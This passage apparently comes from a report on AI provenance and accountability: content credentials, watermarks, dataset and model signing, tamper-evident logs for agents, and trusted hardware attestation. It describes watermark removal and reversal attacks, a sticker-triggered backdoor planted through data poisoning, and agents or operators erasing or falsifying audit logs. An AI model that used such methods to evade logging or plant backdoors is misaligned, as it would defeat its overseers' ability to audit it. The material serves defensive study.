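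Social media platforms often fail to preserve provenance records. In a 2025 Washington Post test (the AI Incident Database has a copy of the article), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms using default settings. No platform kept the credentials on the video or let users see them, and only YouTube displayed any indication of the video's origin. Because the test used only one video, it can't establish how often credentials survive uploading.

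Larger audits have counted the labels that platforms display. These counts do not measure whether manifests survive, because a platform can read a manifest on upload, show an "AI" label and then discard the manifest. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. For a second audit in March 2026, described in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

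Some of these failures occur because platforms read different kinds of mark. Meta AI marks its images with a metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). IPTC reported that Instagram recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. In the same audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

These losses make it hard to draw conclusions from a missing record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that deterring people from removing metadata would require checkers to treat its absence as suspicious, which would in turn require records on all content, real or synthetic. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are fraudulent and have no record, and 5 per cent of the honest ones have an intact record. If the insurer treated every photograph without a record as suspect, it would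 flag 9,405 honest photographs along with the 100 fraudulent ones. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs IPTC's media provenance committee, suggested a better policy to TV Technology, in which material from trusted signers would get an "express lane" and the rest would go through ordinary checks.

### Records that mislead

A surviving manifest can also be misleading. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the C2PA specification with formal methods, which check a protocol's logic mathematically. They also tested the software that implements it.

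An attacker can replace a manifest's timestamp. A timestamp authority signs the manifest's signature together with the current time, but nothing in the manifest's signed data refers to the timestamp, so the attacker can remove it and obtain another. An insurance claimant could make an old photograph of a dented car look as if it was signed after the policy began, provided the signing certificate had not expired and no signed assertion gave the real date.

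Validators can also miss revoked certificates. Nikon revoked the certificate behind the Z6 III forgeries in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the signature on one of them as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because the only method it permits looks up one certificate at a time, and each lookup can reveal what someone is viewing. Its definition of a Valid manifest requires only that no check has found the certificate revoked, so a validator that never checks can still report "Valid". Golaszewski and colleagues recommend compulsory checks and argue that downloadable revocation lists, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better.

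Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's GPS location in the exclusion range so that people can remove it later. The researchers inserted a false location into a Pixel photograph, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed it without detecting the change. Under C2PA's rules, the signer never vouched for that location, but an insurer looking at the validator's screen would have no reason to know this.

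Genuine provenance records can also fail validation. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA addresses this with trusted timestamps, which should allow validation indefinitely, but the standard does not require every signer to obtain one.

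Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA fails all five of their security goals. C2PA claims only two of these goals, and the revocation problem makes it fail both. The researchers added the other three, including that the signature protect every bit of the file. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They also found that C2PA's conformance programme certifies products without a technical review, so a validator certified as conforming may still have these faults.

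### Watermarks as a way back to the record

A watermark can reconnect a picture with a lost manifest. The AI generator encodes an identifier in tiny changes across the picture and stores the manifest in an online repository under that identifier. If an upload strips the manifest, a detector reads the identifier from the pixels and fetches the stored copy. C2PA calls this a soft binding and forbids its use in place of the hash. After compression, the hash in the recovered manifest won't match the picture, so someone still has to compare the picture with the stored preview to check for edits.

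Unlike a signature, a watermark detector makes statistical errors. Suppose that the watermark has 48 bits and the detector accepts a picture if at least 41 agree with the expected ones. In an unmarked picture each bit agrees by chance half the time, so the probability of a false detection is

$$\sum_{k=41}^{48} \binom{48}{k}\, 2^{-48} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in 3.2 million. But a detector that looks up records has to compare the picture with every stored identifier. With a million random identifiers, an unmarked picture has a 27 per cent chance of matching at least one. A recovery service therefore needs longer codes than a service that only asks whether its own mark is present.

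Damage to a picture can cause the opposite error, where the detector misses a mark that is present. If compression leaves each bit correct 95 per cent of the time, the same detector still finds more than 99 per cent of marked pictures. If an attack reduces bit accuracy to 75 per cent, the detector finds only 6 per cent. These figures assume that errors in different bits are independent.

Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked several published image watermarks without access to the detectors. They reported that even the most resistant scheme detected only 43 per cent of marked pictures after the attack. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, warn that a public detector makes attacks easier, because attackers can keep changing a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. They add that paraphrasing can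 defeat any text watermark and that detection works poorly on short texts.

An attacker may also add a watermark to make a real picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look real, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, someone who wants an insurer to reject a genuine photograph of a damaged bumper could use an AI editor that changes a few pixels of the sky and marks the result as AI-edited. The researchers recommend showing where a picture was edited, so that the adjuster could see that the bumper was not altered. They consider results reliable enough for public display only when the validator confirms a securely signed manifest, either directly or after recovering it through a watermark. A watermark used this way helps the validator find the manifest, and if it is lost, the insurer knows no more than it would about any unmarked picture.

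### Marking duties in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the input, are exempt. An AI editor that paints a crack on a bumper alters the input substantially, so its provider must mark the result. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, and a similar duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

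The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, so the deadline for older systems depends on the transitional rule that lawmakers adopted. Article 50 applies to the providers and users of AI systems. It places no duties on the platforms that strip the marks, and it doesn't require cameras to sign real photographs. A fraudster can still send the insurer a picture with no record by removing the mark or using a generator that never added one.

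### What the hash of a dataset proves

The insurer's damage model learned from a dataset of photographs and labels, and nobody can judge the model's training without knowing what was in it. The simplest record is a single hash for the entire collection. For files $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with names $n_1, \dots, n_N$, the owner can compute

$$c = H\big(n_1, H(x_1), \dots, n_N, H(x_N)\big)$$

Anyone who receives the files can recompute $c$. A match shows that nobody has added, removed, renamed or changed a file since the owner computed the hash. C2PA's collection hash works similarly, and the specification gives folders of AI training data as an example use. If the labels are in a spreadsheet outside the folder, someone could relabel every cracked bumper as undamaged without changing $c$.

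A match doesn't prove anything about what happened before the data was hashed. The photographers may never have consented, and the people who labelled the pictures may have been careless. A contractor could also have poisoned the dataset by adding photographs of damaged cars with a small blue sticker, labelled "no damage", so that the model learns to ignore damage when the sticker appears. If the owner hashes the dataset after that, the poisoned version will match the hash.

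In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). The dataset underlay Stable Diffusion and many image generators derived from it, and nobody could list them all. The dataset's hash would have matched throughout, but if each developer had recorded the hash of the version they trained on, investigators could have searched for the affected models after the discovery.

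Large image datasets such as LAION-5B often consist of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. A hash of the list can reveal changes to the addresses but not to the pictures stored there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put up other pictures. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 per cent of the smaller LAION-400M. Checking each picture against a stored hash detects the swap, but it also rejects pictures that the host has only resized.

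Consent and licensing depend on documentation, which is often poor. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited nearly 4,000 public datasets from 67 countries. Fewer than 33 per cent of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet over 80 per cent of the source content in widely used text, speech and video datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Dataset licences therefore often omitted restrictions that applied to the source material. An earlier audit by the same group, covering more than 1,800 text datasets, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70 per cent of cases and that over 50 per cent of entries had errors. Hashing and signing a record does not establish that the licence it lists is correct.

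### Signed models and lists of parts

A model's producer can sign its weights in much the same way. The producer hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for this in 2025 that can also record the signature in a public log. An insurer that downloads the damage model can then confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

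The signature doesn't show that the model is safe. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Someone who uploads such a model can also sign it, and it will pass the check unless the insurer restricts whose signatures it accepts. If the insurer compresses the weights (quantisation) to run the model on cheaper hardware, the original signature doesn't cover the new file, even if everyone still uses the same name for it.

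A build attestation adds a statement about how a file was made. SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks from ordinary software, define formats for these statements. For the damage model, the training system might sign a statement that a certain script ran on the dataset with hash $c$ and produced weights with hash $w$. The verifier has to trust the system that signs the statement. In early 2026 attackers got into the automated release process of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised build system can insert malicious code and still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate system did produce the file.

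A bill of materials lists the parts of a product, with their versions and often their licences. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search its list instead of inspecting every server. The lists get very long. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects, which declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the further packages these required, the total was 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A supplier can also leave parts out of a list, even one it has signed.

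### Four missing properties

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that the supply chain of AI systems lacks.

| Property | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Anyone can independently confirm that a model is what its producer claims | The hash identifies the weights but not the training behind them |
| Versioning | An operator can fix a working combination of parts and return to it | A provider replaces the model behind its service and withdraws the old one |
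| Observability | An operator can detect a change in behaviour and trace it to one part | Answers get worse while response times and error rates look normal |
| Traceability | Someone can follow a deployed model back to all its inputs | A model merged from several others has many parents in different organisations |

Versioning AI systems is harder than versioning ordinary software because their parts depend on each other in ways that are not recorded. For example, the insurer's system may look up repair manuals through an index of numerical codes that a separate model computed from the text. If the insurer updates that model without rebuilding the index, the system retrieves the wrong pages without reporting an error. When an outside provider changes a model, the customer may be unable to reverse the change. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime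 numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months, while its users could not select the earlier version.

The operator could make such changes traceable by recording which version of each part produced each answer. Suppose the insurer rebuilds its index, tightens a content filter and edits the model's instructions within two weeks, and the estimates then get worse. If it has a record for each answer, it can compare estimates from before and after each change, whereas otherwise it may learn of the problem only from complaints.

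The hardest problem is verifying that a model came from its declared training process. An independent party can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. A mismatch means something is wrong. This test rarely works for training, because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In common 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units that may finish in a different order each time. The small differences grow over millions of training steps, so the final weights and their hash differ.

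A hash mismatch after honest retraining therefore doesn't reveal a backdoor. If an attacker took over the training cluster and planted one, the model could still have a valid signature and attestation, and the insurer would learn nothing by retraining it and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is accurate enough for large runs across many machines but too strong for small runs on fixed hardware, where developers can often force identical results by accepting slower training.

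Their most practical proposal is to check the deterministic steps by hash and use other evidence only for the training step. The insurer could ask for the raw dataset, the prepared dataset, the trained weights and the compressed weights, each with its hash. It could then repeat the preparation and the compression with the same software and settings, and the results should match exactly. This would reveal a backdoor added during compression. To detect one added during training, the insurer would need evidence from the training process itself, such as a hardware-signed record of what the cluster ran or a statistical comparison with repeated training runs.

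## Tamper-evident logs

A provenance record describes a single file. An insurer reviewing a month of automated payments needs more information, such as which model version priced each claim, what instructions the model had, and the order of events. Companies usually keep this information in a log, but an ordinary log is a text file or database table in which an administrator can change a line without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets anyone detect such a change if they saved a short value computed from the log beforehand, though it doesn't prevent the change.

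### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain like the one in the ETH Zurich signing chip, where the hash $h_i$ of each entry also covers the previous hash. If someone later alters the fifth entry, $h_5$ changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who recorded $h_{1000}$ before the change can recompute the chain and find that the value no longer matches. The auditor has to keep the recorded value out of the operator's reach, because an operator who rewrites an entry can also recompute all the later hashes. Checking a single entry is slow, since the verifier has to hash every entry after it.

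A Merkle tree makes this check fast. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the hash of an entry $d$ and the hash of a pair as

$$\mathrm{leaf} = H(\mathtt{0x00} \parallel d), \qquad \mathrm{node} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \parallel \mathrm{left} \parallel \mathrm{right})$$

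The different first bytes stop an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

A tree with four entries is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that a claims log records the arrival of a photograph, the model run, an estimate of £400 and the approval of the payment. In place of SHA-256, take a toy function that combines two numbers, $T(x, y) = (3x + 7y) \bmod 101$, and let the four leaf hashes be 12, 45, 30 and 71. Then

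$$T(12, 45) = 48, \qquad T(30, 71) = 82, \qquad T(48, 82) = 11$$

The root is 11. To prove to the claimant that the £400 estimate is in the log, the operator sends 71, the neighbouring leaf hash, and 48, the hash covering the other half of the tree. The claimant hashes the estimate to get 30, combines it with 71 to get 82, combines 48 with 82 to get 11, and compares the result with the root. If the operator changes the estimate to £4,000, its leaf hash becomes 64 and the root becomes 18. With the toy function, unlike SHA-256, anyone could work backwards to find a different entry that gives 11.

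The hashes that the operator sends form an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A tree with $2^{30}$ entries, or about 1.07 billion, has 30 levels above the leaves, so a proof for one entry takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

### Tree heads and consistency proofs

The operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to everything in the log so far. If the operator later can't produce entries that hash to the root, the signature is evidence against the operator.

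A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose that an auditor kept the root $k$ of the four-entry log, and that the log has since grown to seven entries. The three new entries form a subtree with hash $l$, and the new root is

$$H(\mathtt{0x01} \parallel k \parallel l)$$

The operator therefore needs to send only $l$. The auditor combines it with $k$ and compares the result with the new signed root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, it could not find a value of $l$ that gives a match. Proofs get longer when the old size is not a power of two. For example, the proof for a log that grows from three entries to seven needs four hashes. A proof for a log of $n$ entries never needs more than $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, which is 31 when $n = 2^{30}$.

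### Why a log needs witnesses

An operator can pass all of these checks and still deceive people by keeping two logs. The claimant sees a log with an estimate of £400, and the insurer sees one with an estimate of £4,000. Each log grows correctly and has valid signatures, so neither person can detect the deception alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods don't catch this, and they leave the remedy outside their specification.

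The usual remedy is outside witnesses. A witness stores the latest tree head it has seen and asks for a consistency proof with each new one. If the new tree extends the old one, the witness countersigns the head. The claimant and the insurer then accept only heads with enough countersignatures. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories, so with $n$ witnesses and a threshold of $t$ signatures, the operator needs at least $2t - n$ dishonest witnesses to get both accepted. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough. With a threshold of four, the operator needs three, but no new head can be accepted while two witnesses are offline.

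Witnesses check only hashes and don't need to read the entries, so the log can stay confidential. This also means they will countersign a log even if its entries are false.

### Certificate Transparency, Sigstore and the IETF's general design

Certificate Transparency applies these methods to the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's domain to the wrong person, that person can pose as the bank. Authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate. Browsers can reject certificates that lack these timestamps. The bank, or a company working for it, watches the logs for certificates that the bank never requested. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but it can't easily get browsers to accept the certificate while keeping it secret.

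Version 2.0 of the protocol, RFC 9162, has only experimental status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It formally replaces RFC 6962, but software for the older version remains in use. A 2025 developer discussion, *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs*, pointed to a client for RFC 6962 and another for a newer interface called static-ct-api.

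Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, similarly records signatures in a public log called Rekor, so that the owner of an identity can notice a signature that someone else made in its name. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the redesigned log collects entries into batches and returns an inclusion proof after a few seconds. Publishers should store this proof with the software so that users can check it without contacting the log. The log no longer supplies signed timestamps, so the signing software gets them from a separate service.

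Sigstore's progress with witnesses is less clear. Its alpha announcement, *Rekor v2*, listed built-in witnessing among the main changes, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes it as a feature. But when Sigstore released the new version for general use, it said witnessing would follow "soon". A company that relies on Rekor to rule out split views should check whether outside witnesses have signed the log's current tree heads.

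The IETF has also published a design for logging statements of any kind, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. A transparency service checks the signature on a statement, applies a published admission policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. If a document is sensitive or very large, the signer can submit a statement containing only its hash. A model's producer could register its list of parts or its test results, and a customer could later see whether the producer had changed its account.

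This architecture became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, as of late November 2026 the accompanying programming interface was being prepared for publication, and one receipt format was awaiting a review in December. The page also lists more than a dozen drafts on records of AI agents' actions. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the working group has adopted none of them, so the IETF has no agreed format for agent logs.

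### Logging models and agents

An AI provider could log a hash of a model's weights at each release. If the log is public, customers can notice each declared change, and the provider can't backdate a model. But the log stays intact if the provider swaps the model without logging the change, so something must also connect the running service to a logged release, as Apple does for its cloud software with attested servers.

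Prompts and outputs are usually too private to publish. A provider can instead log a cryptographic commitment to each prompt and output, and disclose the contents only in a dispute. An insurer, for example, could then show that the log contained a commitment to a £400 estimate before anyone contested it.

Agents need more detailed logs. An agent is a model that uses tools such as databases, email or a payment system, often over many steps. If the insurer's agent pays a fraudulent claim, an investigator has to know what the agent read, which tool it called, which rule allowed the call and whether a person approved it. Several recent systems keep such records. BlockA2A, a 2025 design, records interactions between agents on a blockchain. In 2026 three further systems appeared with measurements of their overhead:

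- Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with a Merkle tree for every batch of events and publish each batch's root on a blockchain.
- Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, packs a whole agent run into one signed, timestamped file and enters it in a Merkle log.
- Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, presents PunkGo, a program that logs and restricts what agents do on a person's own computer.

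| System | Time or throughput | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds per event (median) | 512 bytes per event | Tests used mostly synthetic events |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | At most 61.6 uploads per second | Not compared here | Captured about two thirds of the expected evidence |
| Zhang | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action (median), about 400 actions per second | 448-byte proofs at 10,000 entries | No defence against the computer's administrator |

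The three times are not directly comparable. The first is for recording an event on one machine, the second is for uploading finished runs over a network, and the third is for processing an action, including permission checks. Still, a model typically takes seconds to answer, so either local recorder adds negligible delay.

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but plain logging of the same events took 20, so their system added about 27. They project that publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. In tests at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, the hash chain alone missed an edit or deletion of the last event because no later hash depended on it. The Merkle tree caught these cases. Only the published roots exposed a forked log, which is an instance of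 the split-view problem. The blockchain serves as a witness because everyone can read the same root.

The recorder also made incidents easier to investigate. A text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one relevant, whereas a search of the recorder's labelled fields found the right entry directly. Cryptography contributed little to this benefit, which an operator could also get from a well-structured ordinary log.

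Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured how much of the expected evidence reached the record, which most tests leave out. NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every call through a common tool interface, but its overall completeness was only 0.652 because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. An experiment with 314 machines lost no uploads, but the slowest 1% took at least about 27 seconds. The system can also replay a run with stored model answers instead of live ones. Only two of ten replays that used tools finished, because the system had no stored tool responses to supply.

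Zhang wants people to have a reliable history of what agents did on their behalf, and treats the agent as the adversary. PunkGo's log protects against an agent that tries to erase the record of its actions. But the computer's owner can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the whole tree. The owner can use the log to check on an agent, but an insurer should trust it little more than the owner's word unless an outsider holds earlier roots of the tree.

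### Limits and their remedies

Hashing can't reveal events that were never recorded. In the flight recorder, a missing batch breaks the chain, but an event that never entered a batch leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway to the agent's tools inside an attested TEE, so that a verifier can check that an unmodified recorder handled the calls. Certificate Transparency offers a stronger remedy when an action depends on an outside party, who can make unlogged actions useless by rejecting them. Just as a browser can reject an unlogged certificate, a bank could reject a payment instruction without an inclusion proof. Rejection doesn't help with actions that need nobody else's cooperation, such as reading a claimant's medical file, and the attested recorder doesn't capture calls that bypass the gateway.

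An operator can also log an event on time but record it falsely, for example by entering £4,000 when the model returned £400. The log then preserves the false figure and proves that it was logged. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" and only holds them accountable. The best remedy is to have someone with different interests sign the part of the record they know about. The bank can sign the payment confirmation, and the employee who approved the claim can sign the approval with a personal key. This fails if the parties collude or the signer is mistaken. It also doesn't cover the model's output, which usually nobody outside the provider observes, so evidence for the output has to come from the computation itself.

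An operator may also log events late, waiting until a claim goes wrong and then writing a convenient entry. A timestamp or a blockchain record proves that the entry existed by a certain time, but not that the operator wrote it when the event happened. Publishing roots on a fixed schedule, with an outside monitor that raises an alarm when one is overdue, limits how long the operator can wait. At one event per second, batches of 100 let the operator rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the projected cost for 100,000 events from $2.30 to $22.95. A system that logs one event an hour would take over four days to fill a batch of 100, so it should publish at fixed times instead. The monitor still can't distinguish a deliberate delay from a network failure, and the operator can still rewrite events within each interval.

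If a thief gets the signing key, the damage depends on how the log protects its old entries. In 1999 Schneier and John Kelsey proposed changing the key after every entry:

$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

The machine erases each key after use, while a trusted party keeps the first one for checking. An attacker who breaks in at entry 1,000 finds $K_{1000}$ but can't reverse the hash to forge entry 999. Outside witnesses also protect old entries, because they already hold the earlier roots. New entries are harder to protect, because even if a hardware chip prevents the attacker from copying the key, an attacker who controls the machine can still use the chip to sign. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds NovaFabric's key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. The log could require a second signature from another organisation, but this helps only if that organisation checks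 the event before signing.

Permanent records also conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often entitles people to have their personal data erased, but deleting a log entry makes the log fail verification. Operators can avoid most of this conflict by logging only a commitment and storing the data elsewhere in encrypted form. To erase the data, they destroy every copy of it, its decryption key and the commitment's random value. The commitment stays in the log, so the tree still verifies.

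Key management can undermine erasure by key deletion. The flight recorder derives each event's key from a key for its batch, and the batch key from a master secret. Deleting only the event's key doesn't make the entry unreadable, because the operator can derive the key again. The operator also has to deal with the batch key and the master secret, without losing access to everyone else's records. Using an independent random key for each event would avoid this problem but require storing more keys. Even successful erasure leaves behind the time of the event and perhaps the name of the tool, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it always satisfies the GDPR. Erasure also removes evidence, since nobody can check afterward what the entry contained.

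### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act classifies uses such as recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, along with many medical devices. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not estimates of car damage, so Article 12 would probably not require a motor insurer to log anything when it uses AI for those estimates.

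Zhang gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules become enforceable, but the EU has since postponed them. An amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues that the Act's logging duty presupposes evidence an independent party can check, but the wording of Article 12 doesn't require such evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it prescribes neither a blockchain nor cryptographic tamper evidence, and a provider could meet it with an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, which offers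 little protection against a provider that rewrites its own log.

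## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A log can't show that a recorded repair estimate is what the model returned, so that evidence has to come from the machine that runs the model. If the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that even the provider can't tamper with, the program inside can sign each estimate with a key that never leaves the TEE. The insurer can use remote attestation to check whether the key belongs to such a program, without having seen the machine.

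Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process and had little protected memory. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, which can hold a language model.

### Remote attestation step by step

The process begins when the machine starts. In a measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and the hardware adds that hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

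$$r_i = H\big(r_{i-1} \parallel H(\mathrm{component}_i)\big)$$

The toy function from the claims log, $T(x, y) = (3x + 7y) \bmod 101$, shows the effect. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the firmware, the operating system and the model server have the hashes 12, 45 and 30. The register moves to 84, then 62, then 93. If someone tampers with the operating system so that its hash becomes 46, the values are 84, 69 and 13 instead. The altered system can't erase the evidence of tampering, because its hash entered the register before it ran.

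The final value, the code measurement, often leaves out the model's weights because they are so large that the operator loads them after the machine has started. The measured program therefore has to hash the weights and include the hash in the attestation. Otherwise the attestation identifies only the serving software, and the provider can load any model into it.

Next the insurer sends a challenge, a random number $n$ that it has never used before. The program in the TEE generates a key pair and asks the hardware to sign the measurement $m$ together with the new public key $pk$, the weights' hash $w$ and the challenge:

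$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{SK_{\mathrm{chip}}}\big(m \parallel H(pk, w, n)\big)$$

Without the challenge, the provider could record an attestation, swap the software, and replay the recording. Without $pk$, it could forward the challenge to a genuine TEE and then answer the insurer's requests from an ordinary server.

The insurer checks the signature with the chip's public key, and checks that key through a chain of certificates that ends at the chip vendor. It should also check that the vendor hasn't revoked the key and that the firmware version has no known flaws. Then it compares $m$ with its list of approved measurements and $w$ with the hash of the model it is paying for. If everything matches, it encrypts the photograph to $pk$. The TEE returns the estimate, signed together with the photograph's hash, so the provider can't substitute another photograph or change an estimate of £400 to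 £4,000.

A measurement is only a string of digits, so somebody has to decide which measurements belong on the list of approved code. If anyone can compile the published source code and get the same measurement, the insurer can hire a reviewer to read the source. Otherwise, the insurer has to trust whoever supplied the list. The measurement also describes the software only at the moment of loading, so an attacker who exploits a bug later can change what the program does without changing $m$.

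### Confidential GPUs and what they cost

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a TEE in the main processor doesn't protect data sent to an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a joint attestation in which the verifier receives one signed statement about the virtual machine from Intel's TDX and another about the GPU from NVIDIA. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes verification. The hardware then encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs.

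Two studies from 2026 measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on GPUs and got quite different results. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a single H100 from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, used a server with eight newer B200 GPUs.

| Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
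|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15% lower throughput, 21.8% longer wait for the first token |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% lower throughput, 27.8% longer wait for the first token |
| One B200, standard serving software | About 35 to 39% |
| One B200, patched and tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, the same model | About 3% |
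| Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but they calculated these as percentages of throughput in confidential mode. Measured against normal operation, Mistral's throughput fell by 15 per cent, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second. They also found that the larger model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, with 0.84 completed per second, while in normal mode it reached 1.01 per second at 40. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity as a first guess.

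Most of the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid saw on standard software comes from communication, since the GPU calculates about as fast in either mode. Sending one unit of work to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 over the encrypted control channel. An artificial test of one text-generation step, with about 181 such submissions, slowed from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Training slows down more because traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid.

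Wang and colleagues didn't profile where the time went, so it isn't clear how much of the H100 penalty similar tuning would remove. The vendor's low figures come from one server that its own engineers had tuned, so a customer who installs standard software should expect overhead closer to the high figures. Confidential mode also disables some profiling tools and fine-grained timers because they could leak secrets, which makes a slow system harder to diagnose. Neither study tested whether the protection holds, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off.

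### Safety benchmarks inside a TEE

A regulator may want to know how a model scores on a safety benchmark when the provider won't hand over the weights and the auditor won't hand over the questions, since the provider could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both into a TEE. Their design has three steps:

1. Preparation, which is optional. A TEE compresses the model $M$ into a smaller version $M_q$ and attests that $M_q$ came from $M$.
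2. The audit. The provider and the auditor each verify a fresh TEE, then encrypt the weights and the test material to its key. The TEE runs the audit code $AC$ on the audit data $AD$ in a sandbox, so that malicious code in either upload can't interfere with the measurements. It releases a single overall result $R$.
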